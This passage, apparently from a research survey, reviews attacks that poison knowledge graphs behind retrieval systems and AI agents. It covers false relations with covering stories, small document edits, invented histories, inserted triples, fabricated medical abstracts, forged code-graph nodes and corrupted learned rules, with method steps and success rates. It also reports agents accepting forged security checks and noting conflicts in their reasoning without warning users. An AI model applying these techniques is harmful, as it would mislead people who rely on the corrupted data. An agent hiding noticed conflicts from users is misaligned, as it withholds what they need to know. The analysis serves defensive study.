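1. A language model breaks each question into its likely reasoning steps and identifies relations that several questions share. The attacker picks the relation that covers the most questions, crosses those questions off, and repeats until none are left.
2. The attacker writes text that states a competing relation, such as (S, audited_by, G). To avoid an obvious contradiction, the text includes a covering story in which the new relation came later, replaced the old one, and did so for a plausible reason. In this case, S might have changed auditors after a merger.
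3. The attacker adds supporting relations that connect further entities to both G and S. These give G more links and place it in a community with other relevant entities, so retrieval ranks the false relation higher.

By default, the researchers wrote three versions of each false relation and added five supporting entities, with at most 30 tokens in each text. The table compares the results with those of PoisonedRAG:

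| Questions | PoisonedRAG, plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | GragPoison, GraphRAG | Tokens per question, PoisonedRAG | Tokens per question, GragPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% | 148 | 122 |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% | 154 | 105 |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 165 | 133 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 138 | 117 |

GragPoison did about as well against GraphRAG as PoisonedRAG did against plain retrieval, or slightly better, and it needed 16% to 32% less text. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 68%, but this seems to be a mistake, since GragPoison used 68% as much text as PoisonedRAG on the geography questions. The reduction depends on the target questions sharing relations.

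The supporting relations contributed most to the attack. Using three instead of none raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points. The most important part of the covering story was the claim that the change was recent. Leaving it out lowered the success rate by 18 points on average, compared with 12 for the reason and 7 for the explicit statement that the old relation no longer held. The researchers chose dates after the language model's training had ended, so its training data could not cover the supposed change.

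These success rates probably include some ordinary mistakes, because the main test counts any incorrect answer as a success, even if GraphRAG would have got the question wrong without the attack. The researchers also report success rates of 74% to 95% in a targeted test, where the answer had to match the attacker's choice. But PoisonedRAG's rates are the same in both tests, which could be right only if every wrong answer in the main test was the one the attacker wanted. The targeted comparison therefore needs some caution.

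A version of GragPoison can also work without access to any documents. *ShadowMerge* (2026), a study of agents that store their memories as a graph, adapts the attack as a baseline. In this version, the attacker gets the agent to save one note containing the false relation and up to three supporting notes.

### Editing a few words of existing documents

Adding a document may attract attention, and some collections don't accept new documents. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can only edit existing text, such as a Wikipedia article.

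Their targeted attack uses the structure of the graph to decide what to edit. The attacker picks an entity that the question depends on, such as F, and gives each community that contains it a vulnerability score:

score = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the number of links the entity has within the community, C measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other entities, and L is the length of the community's summary. Suppose F has D = 4 and C = 0.5 in two communities, whose summaries have lengths of 99 and 999. With natural logarithms, the scores are 7.5 / 4.6 = 1.63 and 7.5 / 6.9 = 1.09. The attacker chooses the first community because a change to F should affect a larger share of a short summary.

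The attacker then ranks only the text chunks about F and its direct neighbours, using a weighted sum of the importance of the chunk's entity in the graph (50%), similarity to the question (30%) and emotional tone (20%). A language model rewrites the top chunks to support the false answer while still reading naturally.

Wen and colleagues tested this attack on *The Little Prince* and on Wikipedia's articles about the 2008 financial crisis and the Japanese asset price bubble. It produced the intended answer for 93.1% of the questions about the book, 89.5% about the crisis and 91.2% about the bubble, compared with 69% to 72% for PoisonedRAG. Rewriting one chunk succeeded 56% of the time, and rewriting three succeeded 91%. But each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes a success rate by three to five percentage points.

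The edits were probably larger than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports 48 changed words out of 94,496 in *The Little Prince*, but 48 was the smallest edit, and the average was 155. The total also looks doubtful, because the book has only about 17,000 words in English. If 94,496 is a count of characters, the average edit changed nearly 1% of the words, not 0.16%.

How much access the attack needs is also unclear. According to the paper, the attacker can't see the graph, yet the vulnerability score depends on the graph's communities and their summaries. Chen and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because they thought it required full access to the database. An attacker without that access could perhaps build a similar graph from the same public documents.

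The universal attack by Wen and colleagues breaks the references that connect different mentions of the same entity. It doesn't need the graph or a target question. Suppose a report says that F audited S and that "it", meaning F, holds an accreditation. If an attacker replaces "it" with "the organisation concerned", the extraction software may no longer attach the accreditation to F. The graph then lacks a link needed for the answer, even though the report still contains the information.

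To choose the edits, the attacker has a language model find such references in each chunk and propose alternative wordings. The attacker then extracts entities and relations from each version and prefers the rewrites that change them most. The scoring formula is also supposed to keep the meaning close to the original, but as printed it gives a higher score to text whose embedding is less similar to the original's.

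The attack changed 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince*. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to references, reduced accuracy only to 85% in both systems. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which would be consistent with a test of 20 questions. In that case, GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10.

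In GraphRAG's graph of the war article, only 28% of the original relationships remained after the attack. The researchers attribute this to single entities splitting into several nodes. However, splitting should have increased the number of nodes, which fell in all four graphs they tested, from 347 to 327 in this one. Language models can also extract different facts from the same text on different runs, so the edits may not have caused all of the change.

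### Presenting a false fact as the latest development

KEPo, the attack by Chen and colleagues, extends the covering story to a sequence of events. The attacker first asks the system the target question and notes its answer. A language model then writes a short history that begins with invented background, continues to the true fact, and ends with the false fact, which is given a later date and attributed to an authoritative-sounding source.

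For the manufacturer, the history might be that F was accredited under an old scheme, lost its accreditation in March, and regained it in May after a review. This confirms the genuine notice but makes it look out of date. It also names F and the accreditation scheme, so the software can attach the false fact to nodes that already have many links.

Chen and colleagues justify the method with a measure called conditional perplexity, which is high when a text is surprising given what came before. For a text of n tokens with probability p, it is p^(−1/n). Suppose a false statement of 40 tokens has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ given the true fact. Its perplexity is 10. If a linking passage of 40 tokens with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ comes first and makes the false statement almost certain to follow, the perplexity of the whole text is 10^(30/80), or about 2.4.

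This calculation is weaker than it looks, because no 40-token statement is almost certain to follow another. GraphRAG also doesn't calculate perplexity when it builds or searches its graph, so a low value wouldn't directly help the text get added or retrieved. The experiments are better evidence that the history matters. When LightRAG used local search to answer questions about stories, removing the linking passages cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 37%.

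The table gives average success rates over three sets of questions, about stories, medicine and general knowledge. HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system.

| System and search mode | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
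| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Plain text retrieval | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

KEPo was the most effective attack on every graph-based system but had no advantage with plain retrieval. All three attacks did worse with global search because a few false sentences have little influence on the summary of a large community. KEPo succeeded only 10% of the time on the general-knowledge questions with GraphRAG's global search.

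Chen and colleagues also tried connecting the false histories for different questions into one large community of false facts. This raised the average success rates by only one or two points.

A thesis by He includes a small test of a similar idea. He planted invented notices of amendments to UK building regulations, and all 18 answers repeated the invented amendment. Many of them still gave the correct value for the regulation, so a test that checked only the value would have marked them correct.

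### Adding triples to an existing graph

Many systems retrieve from a graph that already exists, such as Wikidata or a company's own. An attacker can insert triples into such a graph directly, without going through extraction. *RAG Safety* assumes an attacker who can read the graph and add to it, but can't delete anything or create new entities or relations. It also assumes that the attacker knows the question but not the right answer.

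One of the test questions asks which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. The attacker first has a language model suggest five plausible wrong answers that already exist in the graph, such as Dutch and Italian. A second model, trained on the graph, suggests paths of relations that could lead to an answer, such as from a person to a nationality and from a country to an official language. The attacker follows each path through true triples up to its last step, reaches Chile, and adds a false triple such as (Chile, official_language, Dutch) to complete the path to a wrong answer.

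The attacker adds up to four triples for each wrong answer, or 20 per question, to a part of the graph that contains about 4,200 triples on average. The table gives results for 1,628 questions from a standard test set, WebQSP:

| System | Right answer first, before | Right answer first, after | Attacker's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 79.6% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.7% | 66.2% | 18.9% |
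| GCR | 78.5% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| G-retriever | 64.5% | 59.6% | 15.0% |

Twenty random false triples had much less effect, reducing RoG's score to 77.3%. RoG may have done so badly in the real attack because the attacker's paths came from RoG's own path-planning model, which is publicly available. The attacker could therefore put false triples where RoG was likely to search. GCR also uses a specially trained model to find paths, but a general-purpose language model makes the final choice and may have filtered out some false answers.

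The study checked where the attack failed for RoG and SubgraphRAG. Both retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the questions, but didn't always use it. On a harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved a false triple. Experiments by He with false documents gave a similar result. The system always retrieved the false text, even with only one false passage per question, but the attack succeeded more often as He added more passages. So most of the resistance in these systems came from how the language model chose between conflicting statements.

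An attacker with access to a GraphRAG installation's files can also alter what the software has derived from the documents. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) examines attacks on community summaries and stored scores, which some systems keep in ordinary files without checking whether anyone has changed them. Inspecting the source documents would not reveal these changes.

### Why the success rates aren't comparable

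The table summarises what each attack needs and what it achieved:

| Attack | Access needed | Amount changed | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GragPoison | Add documents | 105 to 133 tokens of new text per question | 76% to 96% of answers wrong |
| Wen and colleagues, targeted | Edit documents and, apparently, see the graph | 155 to 334 words on average | 90% to 93% of answers as intended |
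| Wen and colleagues, universal | Edit documents | 32 or 60 words per document | Accuracy down from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG |
| KEPo | Add documents and query the system | One text of roughly 100 words per question | Attacker's answer in 10% to 83% of cases with GraphRAG |
| *RAG Safety* | Read the graph and add triples | Up to 20 triples per question | Attacker's answer first in 14% to 43% of cases |

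The attacks can't be ranked fairly by the last column because the papers define success differently. Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer, while Chen and colleagues count only responses that give the attacker's answer without conflicting statements. The choice of questions also affects the success rate. KEPo's average success with GraphRAG's local search falls from 72% to 63% if the results include only questions that the clean system answered correctly.

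An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the test conditions. Three of the studies ran PoisonedRAG against GraphRAG, and it succeeded 58% to 68% of the time in the main tests by Liang and colleagues, 69% to 72% in those by Wen and colleagues, and 6% to 54% in those by Chen and colleagues. GragPoison's results varied even more. On the general-knowledge questions, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 80% with local search and 7% with global search.

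The attacker's level of access also affects how well an attack works. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) compares attackers ranging from those who see only how the system ranks its results to those who know the graph. In one set of tests, attackers who knew the graph cut the average F1 score, which measures how well the answers match the correct ones, from about 31% to 14%.

A thesis by He offers a fairer comparison of attacks on the text and attacks on the graph. He built one LightRAG system from UK building regulations, wrote 150 questions, and gave both attacks the same budget and the same test of success. An attack succeeded if the answer omitted the correct value, contained the attacker's value, and wasn't a refusal. He preregistered the prediction that an attack modelled on GragPoison would do better than one modelled on PoisonedRAG.

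Instead, the text attack did better, succeeding on 33 questions (22%) compared with 22 (15%) for the graph attack. One possible reason is that most of the questions were about a specific value, such as the width of a staircase, so there were probably fewer shared relations for the graph attack to exploit. The system also put up to 20 text chunks in each prompt, which gave the text attack a direct route to the language model. This result comes from one thesis about one system, but it suggests that graph attacks aren't always stronger than text attacks.

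Both rates are also far lower than those that Liang and colleagues reported. The thesis used a 2026 language model, while Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. Newer models may be better at handling conflicting statements, but the questions and the test of success also differed, so the thesis can't show whether the newer model explains the lower rates. The wrong answers that the system did give were hard to spot, because accuracy among answered questions fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack, while the share of answers in a strongly assertive tone fell by only 4.3 points.

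### False abstracts in a medical graph

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how false text affects a graph built from 3,818,528 medical papers. The graph links drugs, diseases and genes, and researchers use such graphs to look for new treatments. The attacker wants a particular drug to rank higher as a treatment for a particular disease, and can add one abstract to the collection, for example by posting a preprint.

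Here the language model writes the false text. The system under attack ranks drugs with embedding models such as DistMult, and no language model reads the graph to produce an answer. The extraction step must therefore add the abstract's false claim to the graph, as in GraphRAG, and the claim must then shift the embeddings in the direction the attacker wants.

The program, Scorpius, first looks for a missing link that would raise the drug's rank without appearing suspicious. The link need not connect the drug directly to the disease. Scorpius then takes a real sentence in which the extraction software has identified the same type of relation and replaces the names. ChatGPT expands the sentence into an abstract, and a smaller biomedical model rewrites it. Throughout, Scorpius preserves the words that the extraction software needs to recognise the relation.

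According to the paper, one such abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The extraction method helps explain how one document among millions can have such a large effect. If papers disagree about how two entities are related, the software takes a majority vote. Scorpius chooses pairs that have no link, so its single sentence is the only vote. An obscure auditing firm would be similarly vulnerable, since there may be no genuine document to contradict a false one.

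Extraction offered only modest protection. In a separate test, the researchers took real abstracts and replaced the drug and disease names. At least 30% of these abstracts created the false link with each of the four extraction methods tested. When the researchers also replaced 60% of the words at random, at least 20% still created it.

A strict filter for suspicious links greatly reduced the attack's effect, but also removed many genuine links. Graphs built from peer-reviewed papers were more resistant than graphs of the same size built from preprints, and larger, more varied graphs were more resistant than small ones. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote. Raising a drug's rank for all diseases at once was much harder than raising it for one.

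Yang and colleagues mixed the false abstracts into their own copy of the literature and didn't publish them. A real attacker would have to get a paper onto a server that the graph's builders use. Anyone considering prescribing or developing the drug would presumably look at more than its rank, so the immediate harm might be wasted research rather than a wrong prescription.

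## What happens when an AI agent queries a corrupted graph directly?

An agent that writes its own database queries skips the steps where GraphRAG loses many false statements, so the main uncertainty is whether the agent will treat a false entry as true.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues use the term "oracle poisoning" for corrupting a graph that agents query, where an oracle is a source whose answers the agent accepts without checking. They tested this attack on a company's working graph of about 42 million nodes, which records the functions in the company's software, the packages it uses, and which functions call which. Agents reach the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

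### The definition and its five preconditions

Let G be a graph with nodes V, edges E and properties P, where a property is a detail stored on a node, such as the date of a function's last review. An agent A queries the graph through a tool T and reaches the conclusion A(T(G)). The attacker adds nodes Vₚ and edges Eₚ and changes some properties, which turns G into

G′ = (V ∪ Vₚ, E ∪ Eₚ, P′)

This is oracle poisoning if A(T(G′)) ≠ A(T(G)) and the agent's reasoning from G′ is internally consistent. If someone restores the false triple (F, has_status, accredited) and the manufacturer's agent then approves supplier S, both conditions hold, because the answer has changed and the agent has applied the approval rule correctly. The formula has no term for deleted nodes or edges, although the attacker can delete them under the researchers' threat model.

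The attack has five preconditions:

1. Agents query a structured store of data.
2. The attacker can write to the store, commonly because tools connect to it with shared credentials.
3. The store doesn't track the origin of individual entries.
4. Agents treat query results as true.
5. Nothing compares the entries with the authoritative source, which in this case is the code itself.

Only the fourth precondition depends on the model, and it is the one the experiments measure. All five still held when the researchers re-examined the company's system after the tests. They also used public documentation to assess four other code-analysis products, including two that accept rules from outside contributors, and judged that one of the four met every precondition. They did not attack any of these products.

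### An input check that doesn't exist

The central scenario involves SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary text, such as in a search box. A program can prevent this by cleaning the input before it reaches the database. A security reviewer might ask an agent whether a piece of code cleans its input.

The researchers added three function nodes to the graph and linked them in a chain. The first supposedly received a user's request, the second cleaned the input, and the third ran the database query. The cleaning function did not exist in the code. Before the change, the agent searched for the first function, found nothing, and replied that it could not confirm that the path included an input check. After the change, it traced the chain and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

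In a follow-up, the agent could also search the company's work items, which are records of planned and completed tasks. They contained no trace of the check, but the agent kept its conclusion, explaining that not every code change has a work item.

This scenario is simpler than a real attack in one respect, because the first function was also missing from the graph beforehand and nothing in the graph contradicted the invented chain. To hide a real flaw, an attacker would have to attach the false check to a real function, and the graph might still show the real path that bypasses the check.

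Other scenarios produced similar errors. An agent recommended a package version that the researchers had invented, 99.0.1, because it was the highest version number in the graph. Another reported that the company was monitoring its security events, although the graph showed the events going to an address that stood for the attacker's. The five scenarios that added nodes needed only 19 in total, or 0.000045% of the graph.

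### How often models accepted the false check

To measure how often models accept such data, the researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool for querying a code graph. They asked each model whether the function was safe from SQL injection and told it to answer yes or no with a brief justification. The tool returned the same three false entries for every query. Each model had 30 trials. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269.

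Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were first rated "mixed". The researchers counted them as acceptances because each was a yes with caveats unrelated to whether the data was genuine. That seems reasonable, but if mixed answers don't count as acceptances, the model's acceptance rate is 80%. The other eight models are at 100% either way.

The tool in the earlier test ignored the query, unlike a real database, so the researchers repeated the whole test with a live database that contained the false nodes. Eight models again accepted the claim every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 again scored 80% under the strict rating. All nine models accepted the invented package version in all 270 trials.

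Across these two scenarios, the models accepted the false data in all 539 valid trials, not counting the live-database check. But the researchers used only two questions, repeating each with the same false data. The results therefore show that the models answered consistently, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models would respond to a different forgery in another part of the graph.

### How skilled the forger has to be

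The researchers also varied the quality of the forgery. A clumsy one used suspicious names such as "hack_sanitize_v2". A basic one had plausible names but a visible flaw, such as the wrong file extension. A competent one, which the main test used, followed the graph's naming conventions and cited OWASP guidance. An expert one added references to code reviews, security tests and audits that never took place.

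The table shows how often three models accepted the false check. It also gives results for a reworded question and for data pasted into the prompt as text.

| Forgery | Question and delivery | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | Yes or no, through a tool | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic | Yes or no, through a tool | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Competent | Yes or no, through a tool | 100% (80% strict) | 100% | 100% |
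| Expert | Yes or no, through a tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Competent | Open-ended, through a tool | 3% | 7% | 55% |
| Competent | Yes or no, as pasted text | 97% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for basic forgeries use the strict rating, so the fair comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a rise from 32% to 80%. The increase is still large for all three models, and copying the graph's naming conventions takes the attacker little effort.

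An attacker can also change the properties of an existing node instead of inventing a new one. The researchers described a real function with its properties changed to mark it as handling input safely and reviewed by the security team. The three models concluded that the function was safe from SQL injection in 97% to 100% of trials. Showing them the earlier, unsafe values as well made almost no difference, presumably because a real fix would have produced the same record. These trials used pasted text. The researchers ran only ten trials per model through a tool, and the models accepted the claim in all of them.

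Forgeries that recommended recognisably unsafe code mostly failed. The researchers planted examples that skipped certificate checks, built database commands from raw input, or contained passwords, and presented them as the company's established patterns. The models accepted them in 0% to 20% of trials, again with ten trials for each of three models. The models had learned in training that such code is dangerous, but they had no such knowledge about the invented input check.

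### The wording of the question

When the researchers asked for an analysis of the function's security instead of a yes-or-no answer, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. The models discussed the evidence and hedged without giving a verdict.

A hedged answer doesn't count as acceptance, even if the model never doubts that the input check exists, so such answers don't show that the models noticed the forgery. A cautious reader might be safer with a hedged answer, but a program that needs a decision has to ask for a yes or no. The researchers describe the yes-or-no form as the most common in practice, which is plausible, but they give no usage figures.

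Other work confirms that wording affects models' answers even when the evidence stays the same. *FramingQA* (2026) tested models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics that named either the correct answer or a wrong one, and the models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact. An employee who asks "Is F accredited?" may therefore get a different impression from one who asks for a report on F, even though both agents read the same false triple.

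### Pasted text and tool results

GPT-5.1 rejected the competent forgery in all 30 trials when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues pasted it into the prompt, but accepted it in all 30 when a tool returned it. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same reversal. The researchers conclude that a test with pasted text can make a model look safer than it will be as an agent. This is a sound practical warning, but the results don't show that tool delivery alone makes models more likely to accept information.

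One problem is that the pasted version was ordinary prose, whereas the tool returned structured data. In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers varied the format and the channel independently. Structured data succeeded every time through either channel. Prose succeeded every time in a user's message but only 40% to 100% of the time in a tool's message, depending on the other settings, so delivery through a tool sometimes reduced this model's trust.

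The names of the nodes also affected the results. For some tests, the researchers had put "SecurityTest_V2_" in front of each name to make cleanup easier. GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted forgery in 20 out of 20 trials with this prefix and in none without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. The prefix changed GPT-5.1's answers as much as switching from pasted text to a tool did. The paper offers no convincing explanation for why a label that should have aroused suspicion made the models accept the forgery.

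Later studies also have mixed results. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), all nine models tested on arithmetic were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when it was attributed to a tool instead of a user. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving six models the same false information. When it was the output of a calculation, the models adopted it 40% of the time from a tool but only 2% of the time from a user. When it was a web search result, they adopted it 75% of the time from a tool and 77% from a user.

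In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) ran small tests in which Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain. The model adopted a false code from a tool's record in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. It never adopted one from an earlier assistant message. But when the user said beforehand that there would be two records, one from a tool and one in plain text, the model adopted the false code from the text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool in 57 of 60.

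A tool's authority therefore seems to depend on the task. It is greatest for calculations, where a program is more reliable than a user's arithmetic. A graph lookup is probably more like a web search. If so, pasting the data into the prompt would offer little protection.

Models treat false facts and false instructions differently. In Syed and Yasaei (2026), *Same Payload, Different Channel*, models built for agent work obeyed malicious instructions 53% of the time when the instructions appeared in a tool's description but only 7% of the time when they appeared in its output, which the models mostly treated as data.

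### Replications and newer models

No independent group appears to have replicated the oracle poisoning experiments. The demonstration used one company's graph, and the acceptance rates come from one agent framework. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* but test a different attack, which requires no false records. In this attack, one user of a shared memory influences which of another user's genuine records an agent retrieves. In a system that ranked facts by how often they had been mentioned, resubmitting a few true facts caused the agent to give wrong answers to 70% of the 66 questions it had previously answered correctly.

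All nine models in the original tests have newer successors. The closest evidence on more recent models comes from web search, where Yang and colleagues replaced correct answers in the results with plausible wrong ones, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of the cases where it reached them. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted it in 33% to 40% of cases. Each model had only 90 questions and one attempt at each, so the differences between models mean little.

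These rates are well below 100%, but they don't show that newer models would resist a poisoned graph better. Many of the search questions were about public facts that the models already knew, while the models had nothing to compare the code graph's false entries with.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied agents that analyse data tables. Their software let each tool run correctly, then altered the result before the agent received it, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. On 118 tasks, the success rate of agents using a GPT model fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the framework. In a smaller comparison on numerical tasks, across the three frameworks used with both models, the success rate fell by 12 to 32 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 35 to 68 points for GPT-5.4-mini. The original tables were unchanged, and the agents could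 have consulted them again.

### Is the error the model's or the system's?

In the main oracle poisoning test, the model had one source of information, was told to use it, and could not check it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues write that the models "function as designed" when they trust data from a tool, and Bronder notes that adopting a false record can be "competent task compliance".

*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of whether agents deceive their users, doesn't treat reliance on a corrupted tool response as sufficient evidence of deception if the agent had no way of knowing about the corruption. Visible warning signs change that judgement. In one case, a tool describes a new membership as monthly but a warning shows a yearly charge of $140, and an honest agent should report the discrepancy.

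By this standard, most of the blame in the main test belongs to the system, whose designers let too many people write to the graph and gave the agent no second source. A human analyst who saw the same three entries might also have answered yes. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show that AI agents are easier to fool than people. The models' answers did go beyond the evidence, which supported only the claim that the graph listed an input check, but requiring a yes or no encouraged this.

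The failure lies more with the models when they have contrary evidence and don't use it. In Kawada and Kellis's tests on certain logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models that had passed on false calculations. In 88% to 96% of these cases, the models noted a conflict in their reasoning, such as a suspicious result, but they seldom warned the user in the final answer. The agents that failed in Tao and Yin's tests could also have found the right answer in the tables.

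More capable models can avoid some of these errors. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested security agents with articles that described invented safeguards. The agents rejected claims that the available source code contradicted. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected some claims that had fooled the older Opus 4, because it knew more about the software. But it accepted false claims about all seven recent vulnerabilities where checking the claim required observing the running software, which it couldn't do.

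Access to evidence may therefore matter more than intelligence. Before the main experiments, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable tool for checking the colour codes. The model used it in every trial and adopted none of 96 false codes. In the tests by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, a second tool that searched the source code made models much less likely to accept the invented input check. Without a way to check, even a much better model could not discover that firm F had lost its accreditation.

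## How can the rules themselves be corrupted?

People write some of the rules in a knowledge base, and programs called rule learners infer others from the stored facts. An attacker can therefore corrupt rules indirectly, by adding or deleting facts so that a learner infers a false rule or misses a true one. An attacker can also corrupt them directly, by adding a false rule or editing an existing one. Either method can do a lot of damage, because a rule applies to every set of entities that meets its conditions.

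### Raising a false rule's confidence

A rule learner searches the graph for patterns and keeps those that hold often enough. The simplest test is a rule's confidence, which is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions in which its conclusion also holds. The earlier pattern about capital cities and international airports has a confidence of 187/195, or 0.96.

Suppose the manufacturer's graph contains 100 registered suppliers, of which 20 are approved. The rule that every registered supplier is approved then has a confidence of 0.20. If the learner keeps only rules with a confidence of at least 0.50, it discards this one. An attacker then adds 30 false triples, each marking a different unapproved supplier as approved. The confidence rises to 0.50, the learner keeps the rule, and the system approves the remaining 50 suppliers. If S is one of those 50, an employee who checked every stored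 fact about S would find nothing false.

Other ways of reaching 0.50 take more work. The attacker could invent 60 suppliers that are both registered and approved, which takes 120 triples. Deleting the registrations of 60 unapproved suppliers would also work, since 20 of the remaining 40 would be approved. Rules with fewer cases take fewer false conclusions to corrupt. A rule that holds in 2 cases out of 10 needs three to reach 0.50, while one that holds in 2,000 out of 10,000 needs 3,000. A learner can reduce the risk from rare patterns by also requiring a minimum number of cases.

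An attacker can use the same arithmetic to suppress a true rule. If the rule holds in 55 cases out of 100, deleting six of its conclusions takes it below the threshold. So does adding 11 false cases that meet its conditions but lack its conclusion.

Passing the threshold may not be enough if the system also uses the confidence as the rule's weight. In the earlier example, S had an approval probability of 0.18 and needed 0.8. A rule with a weight of 0.50 would raise it only to 1 − 0.82 × 0.50 = 0.59. To reach 0.8, the rule would need a weight of about 0.76, which takes 56 false approvals instead of 30.

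A false rule can also outlast the facts that produced it. Suppose the database writes the rule's conclusions into the graph as ordinary triples, so all 100 suppliers are approved. If someone then finds and deletes the attacker's 30 triples, 70 approvals remain. The next time the learner runs, it will give the false rule a confidence of 0.70, higher than the attacker achieved.

### An attack that works through learned rules

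In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues tested the indirect attack. Their attacker tries to make link prediction worse overall, without knowing the test questions or the model that will answer them.

Birthplaces illustrate how changing facts can corrupt rules. A sound rule says that someone born in a city was born in the country where the city is located. An unsound rule says that someone who studied in a city was born in that city's country. Adding the false triple that the film director James Cameron was born in the USA gives the unsound rule another supporting case. Deleting the true triple that the actor Zoe Saldana was born in the USA removes a supporting case from the sound rule.

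The researchers found rules with a learner called NCRL, which samples paths through the graph and records the relations along each one. A neural network picks two neighbouring relations that seem to belong together and replaces them with a single relation, repeating this until only one is left. The confidence of each rule is how strongly this final relation matches the corresponding known relation. Because this confidence is a learned score rather than a count, the arithmetic in the supplier example does not carry over exactly.

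The attack that adds facts has four steps:

1. NCRL learns rules from the graph.
2. For each relation, the attacker takes the ten rules with the lowest confidence that have this relation in the head.
3. The attacker corrupts each of these rules by swapping one relation in its body for another.
4. The attacker applies the corrupted rules to the graph and inserts a sample of the triples they imply, up to the budget.

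The swap in the third step has to produce a rule that still applies to entities in the graph. A random swap might require a place to have a job, which no entity would satisfy. The researchers therefore choose the replacement relation by correlation, which is the share of entities with the old relation that also have the new one.

For example, a weak rule might place every supplier in its auditor's country:

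- (x, audited_by, y) and (y, located_in, z) → (x, located_in, z)

If most entities with a location also have the relation has_clients_in, the attacker puts that relation in the rule's body. The corrupted rule places each supplier in every country where its auditor has clients. If an auditor has clients in 30 countries, the rule would give each supplier it audits 30 locations, nearly all of them false.

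In one test on WN18RR, random replacements left DistMult's MRR at 0.40, about the same as without an attack, while correlated replacements cut it to 0.24.

To choose deletions, the researchers take the 50 highest-confidence rules for each relation and find the stored triples that these rules would also derive. They score each triple based on the confidence of the rules that derive it, and the attacker deletes the triples with the highest scores. This removes the examples from which a learner could have inferred the best rules.

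The table gives Hits@10 as a percentage, with a budget equal to 10% of the training facts. RNNLogic is another rule learner. CompGCN is a graph neural network, which computes an entity's embedding partly from its neighbours' embeddings.

| Graph and model | No attack | Random additions | Additions from corrupted rules | Random deletions | Deletions chosen by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, NCRL | 60.9 | 53.0 | 43.7 | 63.1 | 61.1 |
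| WN18RR, RNNLogic | 52.5 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 46.6 | 36.3 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 49.9 | 47.1 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| WN18RR, CompGCN | 53.8 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| FB15k-237, NCRL | 54.1 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 54.0 | 48.4 |
| FB15k-237, RNNLogic | 48.5 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 45.3 | 38.1 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 48.2 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 45.4 | 44.8 |
| FB15k-237, CompGCN | 53.3 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 |

Adding facts had the largest effect on NCRL itself, which fell from 60.9 to 43.7 on WN18RR. Random false triples alone lowered it to 53.0, almost half of that fall. On FB15k-237, the corrupted rules harmed NCRL barely more than random additions did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that WN18RR is easier to damage because it is sparser, which agrees with the earlier results on embeddings.

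Deletion was the more effective attack on RNNLogic and CompGCN. It cut RNNLogic's score by about a third on WN18RR and a fifth on FB15k-237. But on WN18RR, the chosen deletions had no effect on NCRL's score, and random ones seemed to raise it slightly. Differences of a point or two in this table probably mean little.

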